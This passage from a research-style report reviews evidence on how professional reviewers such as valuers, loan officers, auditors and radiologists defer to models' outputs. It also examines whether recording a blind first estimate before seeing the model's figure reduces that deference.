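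The clearest example, as Rosbach and colleagues point out, is that reviewers search for less evidence. A reviewer who sees $380,000 with a high confidence level might open two comparable sales instead of six and never reach the one that shows what a new kitchen is worth. The appraisers of foreclosed homes used fewer comparable sales when they knew the contract price. A lender could look for the same pattern in AVM reviews, though the final value alone would not reveal it.

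Psychologists call it an error of commission when someone accepts a wrong output, as many people did with the three-bathroom apartment, and an error of omission when someone misses a problem because the system gave no warning. An AVM with no data on subsidence will never warn about it, but a reviewer who is used to warnings about other problems may stop looking for cracks in the walls.

Warnings can therefore make a review worse. Suppose an AVM gets 10 of every 100 valuations badly wrong, and reviewers working without warnings catch 7 of them. The lender then adds a feature that flags 5 of the 10. If reviewers catch every flagged error but stop checking the other files, they catch 5 errors instead of 7. If they keep checking the unflagged files as carefully as before, they should catch 8 or 9. When reviewers rely completely on the warnings, the feature helps only if it flags more of the errors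 than they would have found themselves.

Automation bias may also involve shifting responsibility to the system. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 60% chance that the AVM's figure is wrong and their own is right. If wrongly overriding the model and wrongly accepting its figure carried the same blame, the reviewer should override it. But wrongly overriding it may bring more blame. If it brings three times as much, the reviewer is safer accepting the AVM's figure unless the chance that it is wrong exceeds 75%. The reviewer may therefore accept a figure they still think is probably wrong.

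The nearest evidence comes from Aghazadeh and colleagues. When participants had no information about accuracy, they gave the algorithm a weight of 0.53 if they were deciding whether to sell and 0.72 if they had to report the value to a lender. In a follow-up, people who wanted to be objective favoured the algorithm over the agent more strongly than people who wanted to be accurate. This suggests that people rely on an algorithm partly because its figure is easier to defend. The results don't show that participants felt less responsible for the valuation, and none of them faced consequences for a bad one. A licensed valuer who could be sued over a wrong figure might check the model more carefully.

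### The missing experiment on valuers

No published experiment seems to have shown licensed valuers an AVM's figure and measured how far it moved their own valuations. Evans and colleagues tested software in a valuation experiment in South Africa, but as a way to help reduce bias, not as the source of the anchor. The effect of AVMs on valuers therefore has to be inferred from studies of valuers who saw numbers from other sources and studies of other people who saw a model's number.

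A basic test would not need many valuers. Researchers could randomly assign each valuer to see an AVM figure either 10% above or 10% below a house's value. If the anchoring index were 0.40, the median-based figure for the Polish sample, the two groups' average valuations would differ by 8% of the house's value. With a spread of 8% between valuers, about 17 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

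Testing whether valuers defer more to an AVM than to a colleague would be much harder. It would take four groups, with a high and a low figure under each label. To detect an index 0.1 higher for the AVM, the researchers would need about 500 valuers in each group, or 2,000 in all. Asking each valuer to price several houses would reduce that number, but the valuers might then learn patterns in the model's estimates, as people did in the New York pilot.

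## Do credit reviewers defer to scores and ratings?

The evidence on how professionals respond to a model is better in credit than in valuation, because several lenders have let researchers study reviewers working on real loans. Borrowers also eventually repay or default, so over many loans researchers can tell whether reviewers were right to disagree with the score.

### Why a score and a decision agree

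When the final grade in the bakery's file is the model's 6, the loan officer may agree with it. Or the officer may think the bakery deserves a 5, which is a better grade, but decide that a one-grade override doesn't justify writing a reason and getting a manager's approval. Or the model may have first returned an 8, and the officer raised the bakery's sales figure until it returned a 6.

A bank that counted overrides would treat all of these cases as deference, although the officer who changed the sales figure did not defer to the model. To tell the cases apart, the bank needs to know whether such borrowers later defaulted, what officers do when overriding becomes easier, and what figures they entered before the final ones.

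### A decision before the score

The nearest credit equivalent of a blind first estimate is in *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015). They worked with BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes small unsecured loans to small businesses. A committee decides on each application. It includes the loan officer who visited the business, the branch manager and one or two credit specialists. Nobody else can easily check the officer's figures, because the officer may have estimated a restaurant's sales, for example, by counting the tables served at lunchtime and multiplying by the price of a meal.

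Over four months, Paravisini and Schoar randomly divided 1,421 applications at eight branches into three groups. Committees saw no score for the first group and saw the score before discussing the second. For the third, they made a provisional decision, then saw the score and could revise their decision. The model calculated the score from information already in the file, so the score added no new facts about the borrower.

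| | No score | Score first | Decision first, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per application | 4.7 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Committee reached a decision | 89% | 93% | 95% |
| Issued loans in default within 12 months | 9.5% | 8.8% | 8.9% |

With differences between applications adjusted for, committees spent about 16% more time on those that came with a score, mainly on the harder cases, and left fewer undecided. The extra time suggests that they weren't using the score as a shortcut. Undecided applications cost the bank money because they go to a regional manager or back to the loan officer for more information.

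Most of this improvement came before committees had seen the score. Committees in the group that decided first had reached a provisional decision on 94% of applications by that point. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that expecting the score gave members a stronger incentive to use what they knew, though they can't say exactly why. Members might have worried about looking careless once the score appeared, or felt safer approving a loan when they could point to a score if the loan went bad. Blind estimates may therefore help a lender in a way separate from avoiding an anchor, because people may do more of the work when they know a comparison is coming.

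After seeing the score, committees revised only 8 of 523 decisions. In seven cases they approved a loan they had planned to refer to the regional manager, and in one they referred a loan they had planned to approve. They never switched between approval and rejection.

That doesn't mean they resisted the score. Committees approved about 98% of the applications they decided, so their real choice was usually how much to lend. A committee that cut a loan from $1,500 to $1,100 after seeing the score would count as not having changed its decision. The average amount approved hardly changed, but increases and cuts could have cancelled out.

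For the same reason, the experiment is a weak test of whether seeing the score first made committees defer to it. Approvals, loan amounts and defaults were similar whether the score came before or after the decision. But with roughly 400 issued loans in each of those groups, the true difference in default rates could be as much as 4 percentage points in either direction.

Committees took about 17 seconds longer per application when they decided before seeing the score, a difference that could be due to chance. They had to discuss the file anyway, so deciding first added little work, but a blind valuation would add much more.

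The committees may also have come to know roughly what the score was, even when they didn't have it. In the first month, they decided 8 percentage points more of the applications with a score than of those without. By the third month the gap had disappeared because they were deciding more of the applications without one. Paravisini and Schoar think the committees had learned to infer the score from the file, much as people in the New York pilot seem to have picked up the apartment-pricing formula. Committees might instead have got used to deciding more cases themselves. A bank could test whether members can infer the score by asking them to guess it before they see it.

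Paravisini and Schoar also compared the eight branches with similar ones outside the trial. Default rates were 1.2 percentage points lower at the branches using scores, but the difference is significant only at the 10% level. This is some evidence that committees did not stop using their own knowledge of borrowers. The committee members were professionals handling real loans, unlike the lay people in Green and Chen's loan-risk experiment.

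### When overriding takes effort

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested what happens when disagreeing with a model becomes easier. They studied 428 trade creditors, companies that supply goods and let customers pay later. All subscribed to Credit2B, a firm whose neural network scores each customer and recommends a credit limit. Most used its report as paperwork for approving credit, and some needed a senior manager's permission to depart from it. Costello served on Credit2B's advisory board.

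In November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the lenders got a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit. They were invited in the instructions to use their expertise and private information. Moving the slider changed the report, so a lender who disagreed with the model could still file the correct paperwork.

The gap between the amounts lent and the model's recommendations then grew 18% more among lenders with the slider than among the others, and late payments fell 13% more. Because lenders were assigned at random, both groups should have known roughly the same amount about their customers. So some of the earlier agreement with the model probably came from rules and paperwork, and it made lending worse. But inviting lenders to use private information may also have made them think harder about their customers, which could have helped even if overriding the model had always been easy.

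The improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts, where a supplier is most likely to have information the model lacks. For listed companies, and for private ones with social media, lenders with the slider did no better than those without it. They did worse with customers that many suppliers were competing for. Orders from these customers grew faster, so the lenders may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales. Costello and colleagues followed payments for only two months and did not register these subgroups in advance, so the subgroup results are less certain than the overall improvement.

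The slider also started at the model's figure. A lender who thought a customer should get $50,000 of credit instead of the recommended $30,000 might have stopped at $40,000, because people tend to adjust too little from an anchor. The experiment could have tested this by having some lenders set their own limit before seeing the model's, but it had no such group.

Making overrides harder can also lead reviewers to express disagreement in less visible ways. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, studied 10,568 ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks. A model scored each company's accounts and repayment history. The loan officer then answered seven questions on topics such as management quality, and the model combined the answers with the score to produce a rating from 1 (worst) to 8 (best). To override that rating, the officer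 had to file a report giving reasons. About three quarters of the ratings then needed a credit officer's approval. Loan officers' pay or promotion depended partly on how much they lent, while credit officers' did not.

Loan officers left the model's rating unchanged in 82% of cases. But they proposed ratings about 0.2 grades higher when a credit officer had to approve them, as though they expected the credit officer to take back some of the increase. Among financially strong companies, where the seven answers count most, more favourable answers added 0.21 grades and overrides added 0.05, which could have been chance.

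Loan officers had good reason to inflate answers rather than use overrides, because credit officers reversed about one in six overrides but hardly any of the favourable answers. Loan officers with more experience of the system inflated answers more and used overrides less, which suggests they had learned that inflating answers was more likely to work.

Other differences between the banks may explain part of the inflation, because the banks did not assign the approval requirement at random, and five of the six applied it to either nearly all or almost none of their ratings. Still, a low override rate is poor evidence that reviewers agree with a model, because an officer who wants to raise the bakery's grade can mark its management "above average" instead of recording an override that has to be justified.

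### Getting the model to agree

At a large European bank, loan officers could not override the score on a consumer loan. They could only change the customer's details and run the model again. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, examined 242,011 applications to this bank from 2008 to 2010. The officers' bonuses depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid.

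One officer entered a €4,000 loan application from a customer with an income of €1,900 a month and debts of €23,000. The model rated it 12 and rejected it, because the cut-off was 11. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and lowered the debts to €10,000, which produced a rating of 11. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, saw the application fail again, changed the debts back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

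Officers ran the model 1.83 times per application on average, and the number of attempts jumped for applications that had narrowly failed. The bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 at the start of 2009, so an application rated 12 would have passed in December 2008 but failed in January. The jump moved with the cut-off. Some of the repeats must have been honest corrections, but those should be about as common on either side of the cut-off, and the change gave officers no reason to make more typing errors on applications rated 12.

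Default rates are consistent with this. After allowing for differences between loans, customers and officers, Berg and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of attempts was associated with a 10–15% higher default rate. Defaults were also more common when officers made their attempts in quick succession, and when they had lowered the figures for a customer's debts or expenses, which are easier to understate than income is to overstate. In the published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), they estimate that the bonus scheme reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

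The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt. The €4,000 file would therefore have shown a rating of 11 against a cut-off of 11, and the loan officer would have appeared to follow the model. Berg and colleagues could see the earlier attempts only because one risk management system had stored them, which most officers did not know.

A valuation reviewer could do the same with an AVM that accepts corrections to a property's floor area or condition. A reviewer who needs a valuation of $425,000 but gets $410,000 could overstate the condition of the kitchen and run the model again. This would be similar to what the appraisers who misreported comparable sales did, except that the final figure would seem more authoritative because it came from a model. A blind first estimate would not prevent this, but a log of every input and output would make it visible.

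### Do overrides improve on the model?

At two of the Swiss banks, Brown and colleagues could check which companies defaulted within a year of their rating. For financially weak companies, the seven answers had no effect on the rating, so every upgrade was an override. Where no credit officer had to approve the rating, weak companies that a loan officer had upgraded by one grade were about 4 percentage points less likely to default than similar companies without an upgrade. This is a large difference, since the average default rate in this group was 12.5%, and the loan officers evidently knew something that the companies' accounts did not show.

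Despite the inflation, the proposed upgrades predicted default about equally well whether or not a credit officer had to approve them. But among companies with the same proposed upgrade, those whose upgrade the credit officer reversed were no more likely to default than the others. The credit officers seem to have distrusted upgrades in general without being able to identify the bad ones.

These results rest on only 161 defaults, which may be too few to detect a benefit from the corrections. The upgrades may also look more accurate than they were, because a better rating can get a company a cheaper loan, which is easier to repay. Brown and colleagues cite mortgage research in which review by risk managers did reduce credit risk. They suggest that loan officers have more private knowledge of small businesses than of mortgage borrowers, so a second reviewer has less to add on small-business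 loans.

Swiss loan officers and the officers who re-entered data both raised ratings, but the Swiss officers' borrowers defaulted less and the other officers' borrowers defaulted more. Both results can occur at the same bank, because an upgrade can correctly identify a safer borrower and still be too large. Suppose companies with similar accounts default 12.5% of the time, and those that officers upgrade default 8.5% of the time. If the higher grade is meant for companies with a 6% default rate, the officers have picked out safer borrowers but rated them too highly. A bank should therefore compare the default rate of upgraded borrowers with the rates in both their old and new grades.

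The best recent evidence on loan officers who see an AI's advice first is less favorable. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve a loan, how much to lend, at what interest rate and for how long. A loan officer reads the recommendation, meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who took the application, and then makes the final decision.

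These officers did not always follow the AI, which had recommended rejecting 61% of the loans they approved in 2024. But the company had brought loan officers back in 2023 because a cap on interest rates was making the AI reject too many applicants, so approving some of those applicants was part of their job. The sample also leaves out every application the officers rejected.

Chen and colleagues compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what it would have been on the AI's terms. On average, the officers' decisions reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent, or RMB 1,500 on a loan of RMB 300,000. The officers still did better than the AI on 52% of loans, so their losses were evidently larger, on average, than their gains. A bank that counted only how often overrides turned out well would miss this.

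The officers added more value when their notes recorded details such as support from the borrower's family or the reason for a lawsuit. They added less when they had a personal connection to the borrower, were behind their colleagues in approvals, or were deciding late on a Friday. They also did worse in unfamiliar industries and, to a smaller extent, in the half hour before dinner. None of these factors explains much alone, and the company did not assign them at random. But they suggest that a lender should judge overrides partly by the reasons behind them.

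In July 2024, the company changed officers' incentives by explicitly counting past defaults in their evaluations. After that, officers' personal knowledge of borrowers added more value, and most conflicts of interest did less damage. Complexity and fatigue did more harm, perhaps because officers had more to think about.

*Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. Such encouragement takes less effort than a blind first estimate, but it leaves no record of what the officer would have decided alone.

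People find it harder to outperform a good model without using it. Chen and colleagues describe two studies in which models outperformed people who made lending decisions themselves. In one, by Liu, small-business loan officers used fewer facts than the model and gave too much weight to the most noticeable ones. In the other, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, car-loan underwriters set prices too low to win business. Such lenders would probably have done better if they had deferred more to a model.

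### When reviewers defer too little

Auditors review a bank's estimate of how much it will lose when borrowers do not repay their loans. That estimate depends on the value of the property securing the loans, so reviewing it can involve checking valuations. Auditors often get a second opinion from their own firm's specialists, and firms have been building AI systems to provide one.

Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, tested whether auditors take evidence against a client's estimate less seriously when it comes from an AI. The details here are from an earlier version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*. The participants were 170 auditors at the four largest accounting firms, with about four years' experience on average. Each read about an invented bank whose estimate of loan losses looked too low, which would overstate its earnings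 by $28 million. The case attributed this conclusion to either the audit firm's valuation specialists or its AI. Both versions gave the same evidence and the same assurances of reliability.

The bank's own method also varied. Some auditors read that its staff had used their judgement to update property values, and others that it had systematically applied market price indices. The auditors then said how much the bank should correct its estimate:

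| How the bank updated property values | Audit firm's evidence came from specialists | Audit firm's evidence came from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff judgement | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |
| Market price indices | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |

When the bank used indices, auditors gave their own specialists' evidence a weight of 0.71 and their own AI's evidence only 0.40. A weight of 1 would mean making the full $28 million correction that the audit firm's evidence supported, and 0 would mean accepting the bank's figure.

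The low weight was probably a mistake, because the audit firm had consulted three price indices, while the bank had used only the two that gave the highest property values. Auditors had a higher opinion of the bank's evidence when it looked systematic, whether or not an AI contradicted it. But that higher opinion significantly reduced their corrections only when the contradiction came from an AI.

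The bank's method may matter less than the table suggests. The researchers excluded 29 people who misremembered the source of the evidence or the bank's method. When these people were included, the difference in how auditors responded to the bank's method was no longer statistically significant. Only 4% of participants had worked with AI on an audit, so auditors who now use it every day may react differently.

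These auditors faced a different choice from the lay people who gave an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. The lay people weighed the advice against their own guess, while the auditors weighed the AI's evidence against a figure from a client that had said it did not want to change it. The auditors may have distrusted the AI, or they may have found its evidence harder to defend in an argument with the client.

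Lenders that use AVMs to check surveyors' valuations put their reviewers in a similar position. Suppose a surveyor values a house at $450,000 and the AVM returns $400,000. If the reviewer gives the AVM a weight of 0.40, the value becomes $430,000. If the AVM and the surveyor were equally accurate and their errors independent, the value should have been $425,000, and lower still if the surveyor had used only the most favourable sales. Here the reviewer gives too much weight to the surveyor's figure. A reviewer who estimated the value before seeing either figure would be better placed to judge both.

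How a firm describes its AI can also change how much people rely on it. Gies College of Business (2025) reports newer research by Commerford and Ulla in which reliance depended on what people heard about the system's ability to adapt. A lender could therefore change how much its reviewers defer to a model by rewriting its description, without making the model more accurate.

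## Does estimating before seeing the output reduce deference?

Estimating first reduced deference in some experiments but not in others. The best evidence of a reduction comes from 19 veterinary radiologists, but it concerns their yes-or-no decisions about what an X-ray showed, not their numerical estimates. Deciding first made little difference to average accuracy. People who did so tended to do somewhat better when the model was wrong and somewhat worse when it was right.

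### Why recording a first estimate isn't enough

Psychologists often study advice using the judge-advisor system, in which one person (the judge) hears from advisers but makes the decision alone. *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) compared judges who formed an opinion before hearing the advice with judges who heard the advice first. A lender considering blind estimates needs the same comparison, but many later studies have no advice-first group. Everyone answers, sees the advice and answers again. Researchers can then calculate how far each person moved toward the advice, known as the weight of advice, but not how they would have answered if they had seen the advice first.

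The weight of advice measured after a first estimate doesn't show whether recording that estimate reduced deference. Suppose appraisers value a house at $400,000 on average, then see an AVM's figure of $440,000 and finish at $416,000. Their weight of advice is 0.40, because they moved 40% of the way to the AVM's figure. Recording a first estimate reduced their deference if they would have finished at $424,000 after seeing the AVM's figure first, but increased it if they would have finished at $410,000.

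Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, recruited more than 1,100 online workers for tasks such as dating paintings and spotting sarcasm. Every participant answered each question before and after seeing advice labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. Because only the label varied, the design was good for comparing the two labels. It can't show whether answering first reduces deference, because no group saw the advice before answering.

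Several experiments from 2026 have the same limitation. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) tested what happens after an AI declines to give advice, and *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested advice from several AIs at once. Both collected a first answer from everyone, so neither can show whether answering first reduces deference. *First Impressions* (2026), on AI summaries in online shopping, also drew on earlier experiments in which people judged, received information and judged again.

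The forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* is closer to valuation because the answers were numbers. After recording their own forecasts, people gave a weight of 0.65 to advice from a company's AI and 0.55 to advice from either a personal AI or a human expert, though the margins of error were wide. Rosbach and colleagues found an average weight of advice of 0.51 among the pathologists who estimated tumour cells, measured from estimates the pathologists had made two weeks earlier. So people who have recorded their own number can still move more than halfway towards the advice they receive. These figures don't show whether they would have moved further without recording a number first.

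### Four experiments that changed the order

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen asked lay people online in 2019 to predict either whether borrowers would default or whether defendants released before trial would be rearrested or miss their court date. Each person read 40 short profiles of real cases and gave a probability for each, in steps of 10 percentage points. The researchers randomly assigned participants to groups. One group (124 people for loans and 200 for defendants) saw a statistical model's prediction next to each profile. Another (131 and 186) made their own prediction before seeing the model's, then predicted again. A third group did not see the model's predictions.

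Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, ran a similar experiment in which lay people predicted whether offenders from Pennsylvania would be rearrested. Participants practised on 14 cases without a model, learning the outcome after each. They then judged 25 more with a model's help, and were again randomly assigned to see its estimate either straight away or only after making their own prediction.

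In the third experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021, *To Trust or to Think*) showed 199 lay people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI made suggestions, but it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or press a button to see it. The researchers grouped these last three versions as "cognitive forcing" because each was meant to make people think harder.

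Only the fourth experiment used professionals. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) asked radiologists at a pet healthcare company which of 33 possible findings each of 40 dog X-rays showed, and how likely each finding was. An AI gave its confidence in every finding and put a red triangle next to those it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output alongside the X-ray. The other eight recorded a diagnosis before seeing it and could then revise. The researchers balanced the groups for experience, with a median of nine years in each.

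At BancaMia, some loan committees saw a credit score before discussing an application, and others saw it after making a provisional decision. Approvals, loan amounts and defaults were similar either way. The New York apartment experiments also included both orders, but in separate experiments that differed in other ways.

### Does deference fall?

Deciding before seeing the AI's output reduced deference among the radiologists. Their final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings when they saw its output immediately and 89% when they decided first. The gap looks small partly because most findings were absent, and both the AI and the radiologists usually classified them as absent. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists reported it 71% of the time if they saw the flag immediately and 65% if they decided first.

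The red triangles allow a sharper test. A finding the AI rates at 59% should look about as likely on the X-ray as one rated 61%, but only the second gets a triangle. Any jump at 60% in how often radiologists report a finding is therefore probably due to the triangle. Fogliato and colleagues estimated a jump of 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately and 11 points for those who decided first. By this measure, deciding first cut the triangle's influence by about half.

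Most of the difference came from findings that were not critical to the animal's health. Radiologists reported 76% of the flagged non-critical findings when they saw the AI's output immediately and 65% when they decided first, compared with 67% and 65% for critical findings. The radiologists may have examined critical findings carefully in either case. If appraisers do the same, a blind estimate might have little effect on how they treat an obvious crack in the wall and a larger effect on routine details such as a condition rating.

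These results come from only 19 of the 24 people originally selected. If the 24 were split evenly, four of the twelve who had to decide first never finished, compared with one of the other twelve. Those who dropped out may have found the extra step most annoying.

Deciding first also seems to have made the radiologists ignore the AI instead of weighing its advice more carefully. They revised only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, and changed their minds on about 5% of the findings where they had disagreed with the AI. The BancaMia committees were just as reluctant to revise. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people tend not to reopen a finished diagnosis because doing so takes effort. Confidence may matter too. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), those who were surer of their first answers adopted the AI's less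 often, though this is only a correlation.

The re-arrest experiment had the opposite result. People who predicted before seeing the model's estimate gave final risk estimates closer to the model's than people who saw it straight away. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton had expected anchoring and called the result surprising. Asking people for a second answer may have made them think they should change the first. A lender that shows appraisers the AVM's figure and then asks "Do you wish to revise your value?" might encourage revision in the same way.

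The effect may also depend on whether the answer is a number or a yes-or-no judgment. Participants in the re-arrest experiment gave both a probability and a yes-or-no prediction, and they often left the yes-or-no prediction unchanged when the model disagreed. The radiologists also gave both kinds of answer. The order affected their yes-or-no diagnoses, but for the findings they reported, their likelihood estimates were about equally far from the AI's in both groups. A radiologist who changes a diagnosis from "absent" to "present" has to accept having been wrong, while an appraiser who goes from $390,000 to $400,000 can think of it as fine-tuning. House values may therefore behave more like the probabilities in the re-arrest experiment than like the radiologists' diagnoses, in which case estimating first might reduce deference less, or not at all.

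Green and Chen also collected probabilities, but they measured the model's influence differently in the two groups. For people who predicted before seeing the model's output, they measured movement from each person's own first prediction. For people who saw the output immediately, they measured movement from the average prediction of the group without a model.

The difference matters because people who predict first can learn from earlier cases how the model tends to rate borrowers. Suppose people without a model estimate a borrower's risk of default at 20% on average, and the model predicts 40%. People who predict first have already seen the model's predictions for similar borrowers, so they start at 30% and finish at 36%. The model's influence is 0.60 when measured from their own first predictions, but 0.80 when measured from the 20%. The two groups' influence scores therefore can't show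 which group deferred more.

There is slight evidence that the group that predicted first deferred at least as much. Across the versions of the experiment, groups that copied the model's figure more often tended to make better predictions, and the group that predicted first made the best predictions.

When the AI in the food experiment named the wrong ingredient, people in the cognitive forcing versions followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. But the 48% figure combines deciding first with the 30-second wait and the button. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short delay.

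Estimating first probably reduces deference in yes-or-no judgements, at least among experts. None of these experiments shows a clear reduction for numerical estimates, and most of the participants were lay people.

### Does average accuracy improve?

Green and Chen scored each prediction by taking the difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for a default, 0 for repayment), squaring it, and subtracting the result from 1:

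score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

Someone who predicted a 20% risk of default would score 0.96 if the borrower repaid and 0.36 if the borrower defaulted. These were the average scores:

| | Loans | Defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People without a model | 0.757 | 0.750 |
| People who predicted first, before seeing the model's figure | 0.799 | 0.772 |
| People who saw the model's figure immediately | 0.802 | 0.774 |
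| People who predicted first, after seeing the model's figure | 0.813 | 0.782 |
| The model alone | 0.823 | 0.803 |

Predicting first gave better final scores than seeing the model immediately, but only by 0.011 for loans and 0.008 for defendants. Green and Chen calculate that improving the model itself by about 1% would have had about the same effect. In both settings, people would still have done better by copying the model.

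Even this small improvement is uncertain. The p-values were 0.019 for loans and 0.041 for defendants, but they appear to come from tests that counted every prediction as a separate observation. Each person made 40 predictions, and some people are consistently better at the task than others. If these differences accounted for 2% of the variation in scores, neither result would be statistically significant.

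The second row of the table shows, more surprisingly, that people who predicted first did much better than people without a model even before they saw the model's figure for the current case. About three quarters of their overall gain on loans, and more than two thirds on defendants, was already present at that point. They seem to have learned from the model's predictions in earlier cases. Their first predictions about defendants improved over the 40 cases, and those about loans improved sharply after the first case.

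So predicting first may have worked partly as training, by making people compare their own figure with the model's each time. This would make appraisers' first estimates more accurate, which a lender might welcome, but it would also make those estimates less independent of the model, as in the New York pilot.

The other experiments found even less difference. In the re-arrest experiment, the two groups performed almost identically, even though the task closely resembled Green and Chen's. The radiologists were correct on 91% of findings when they saw the AI's output immediately and 90% when they decided first, while the AI alone was correct on 94%. In the food experiment, people identified the right ingredient 56% of the time when they saw the suggestion immediately and 57% in the cognitive forcing versions.

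This roughly matches the best-weight calculation. When a model is more accurate than the people using it, as in most of these experiments, people who defer to it less lose some of the benefit in cases where it is right. Estimating first would improve average accuracy only if people had been giving the model too much weight, or if estimating first helped them recognise when to ignore the model.

### Do people catch more of the model's mistakes?

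People who are made to think first do seem to catch more of the AI's errors, though the approach has a downside. In the food experiment, people with no AI picked the right ingredient in 49% of the meals that the AI got wrong. This fell to 8% for people who saw the AI's suggestion immediately, and was 27% in the cognitive forcing versions, which made people think first. Cognitive forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

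Yet overall accuracy hardly changed, so people in the cognitive forcing versions must have done worse when the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues' averages imply that these participants picked the right ingredient in about 67% of those meals, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this small loss cancelled most of the much larger gain on meals where it was wrong.

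The radiologists showed the same pattern on findings where Fogliato and colleagues expected experts to agree on the answer:

| | Saw the AI immediately | Decided first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The 4-point advantage when the AI was wrong has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. But it is in the same direction as the food experiment's result.

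People who rely less on a model in general will reject more of its mistakes, even if they get no better at recognising them. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how much people rely on a model from how well they can tell when it is right. Suppose an appraiser and an AVM disagree about ten houses, and a reviewer has to choose one of the two figures for each. The AVM is closer to the true value for six of the houses, and the files contain enough evidence to tell which six, so a perfect reviewer would choose the closer figure for all ten.

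Now suppose a reviewer chooses the AVM's figure for eight of the houses. That is two too many, so the reviewer can get at most eight right. Guo and colleagues call this shortfall reliance loss. If the reviewer actually gets six right, the other two mistakes are discrimination loss, which comes from following the AVM on the wrong houses. The reviewer has then done no better than accepting the AVM's figure every time, which would also have been right for six.

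By this method, the people in the re-arrest experiment who predicted first had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss than those who saw the model immediately. They came closer to following the model as often as they should have, but were no better at choosing when to follow it. The comparison depends on some assumptions, because the people who saw the model immediately never recorded an unaided prediction for those cases.

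Green and Chen's results also suggest that predicting first doesn't help people judge a model. Participants who predicted first relied on its good and bad predictions about equally. Afterwards, those for whom the model had done worse rated its accuracy higher. This mistake is understandable, since they never learned how the cases turned out. Appraisers usually don't find out what a house was really worth either.

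### What to do with a disagreement

Lenders could get more out of a blind estimate by changing who decides when the reviewer and the algorithm disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 yes-or-no judgements from ten data sets, including dermatologists diagnosing skin cancer and lay people detecting fake videos. It examined what people do when an AI contradicts an answer they have already given, but it didn't compare answering before seeing the AI's output with answering after.

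People mostly kept their first answer after seeing the AI's. They switched in 34% of cases where the AI was right and 20% where it was wrong. Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which the person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer settles any disagreement. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong.

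In every 100 cases, the AI correctly contradicted the person in about 21 and wrongly contradicted them in about 13. The switching rates therefore imply:

| For every 100 cases | Mistakes corrected | Right answers lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person sees the AI's answer and decides | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| A second person breaks the tie | 15 | 7 | 8 |

The tiebreaker procedure was more accurate in all ten data sets, by 4.5 percentage points overall, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. People tend to struggle with the same cases as the AI, so the second person often made the AI's mistake independently. A lender that mainly wants accurate values might prefer a tiebreaker, while one that mainly wants to catch the AVM's worst errors might do better to investigate every large disagreement.

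House valuations would also need a rule for what counts as a disagreement, such as a gap of more than 10%. Tiebreaks can also add a lot of work. Berger and colleagues found that 22% to 49% of cases needed one, depending on the data set. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* cites a Swedish breast screening trial in which an AI replaced one of the two radiologists who independently read each scan. The new arrangement found about as many cancers but sent 38% more cases to arbitration.

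Leaving reviewers to decide which disagreements to refer to a colleague would be risky. When the veterinary radiologists reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who saw its output from the start wanted a second opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who decided first. For critical findings, the rates were 22% and 9%. People who have already committed to an answer may feel less need to check it, though the numbers are small and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

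For a lender, this suggests using software to compare the appraiser's blind estimate with the AVM's figure. If the gap is large, the software can send the file for investigation before the appraiser can revise the estimate or dismiss the gap. This check would work even if estimating first had no effect on the appraiser's final value.

### Does it take longer?

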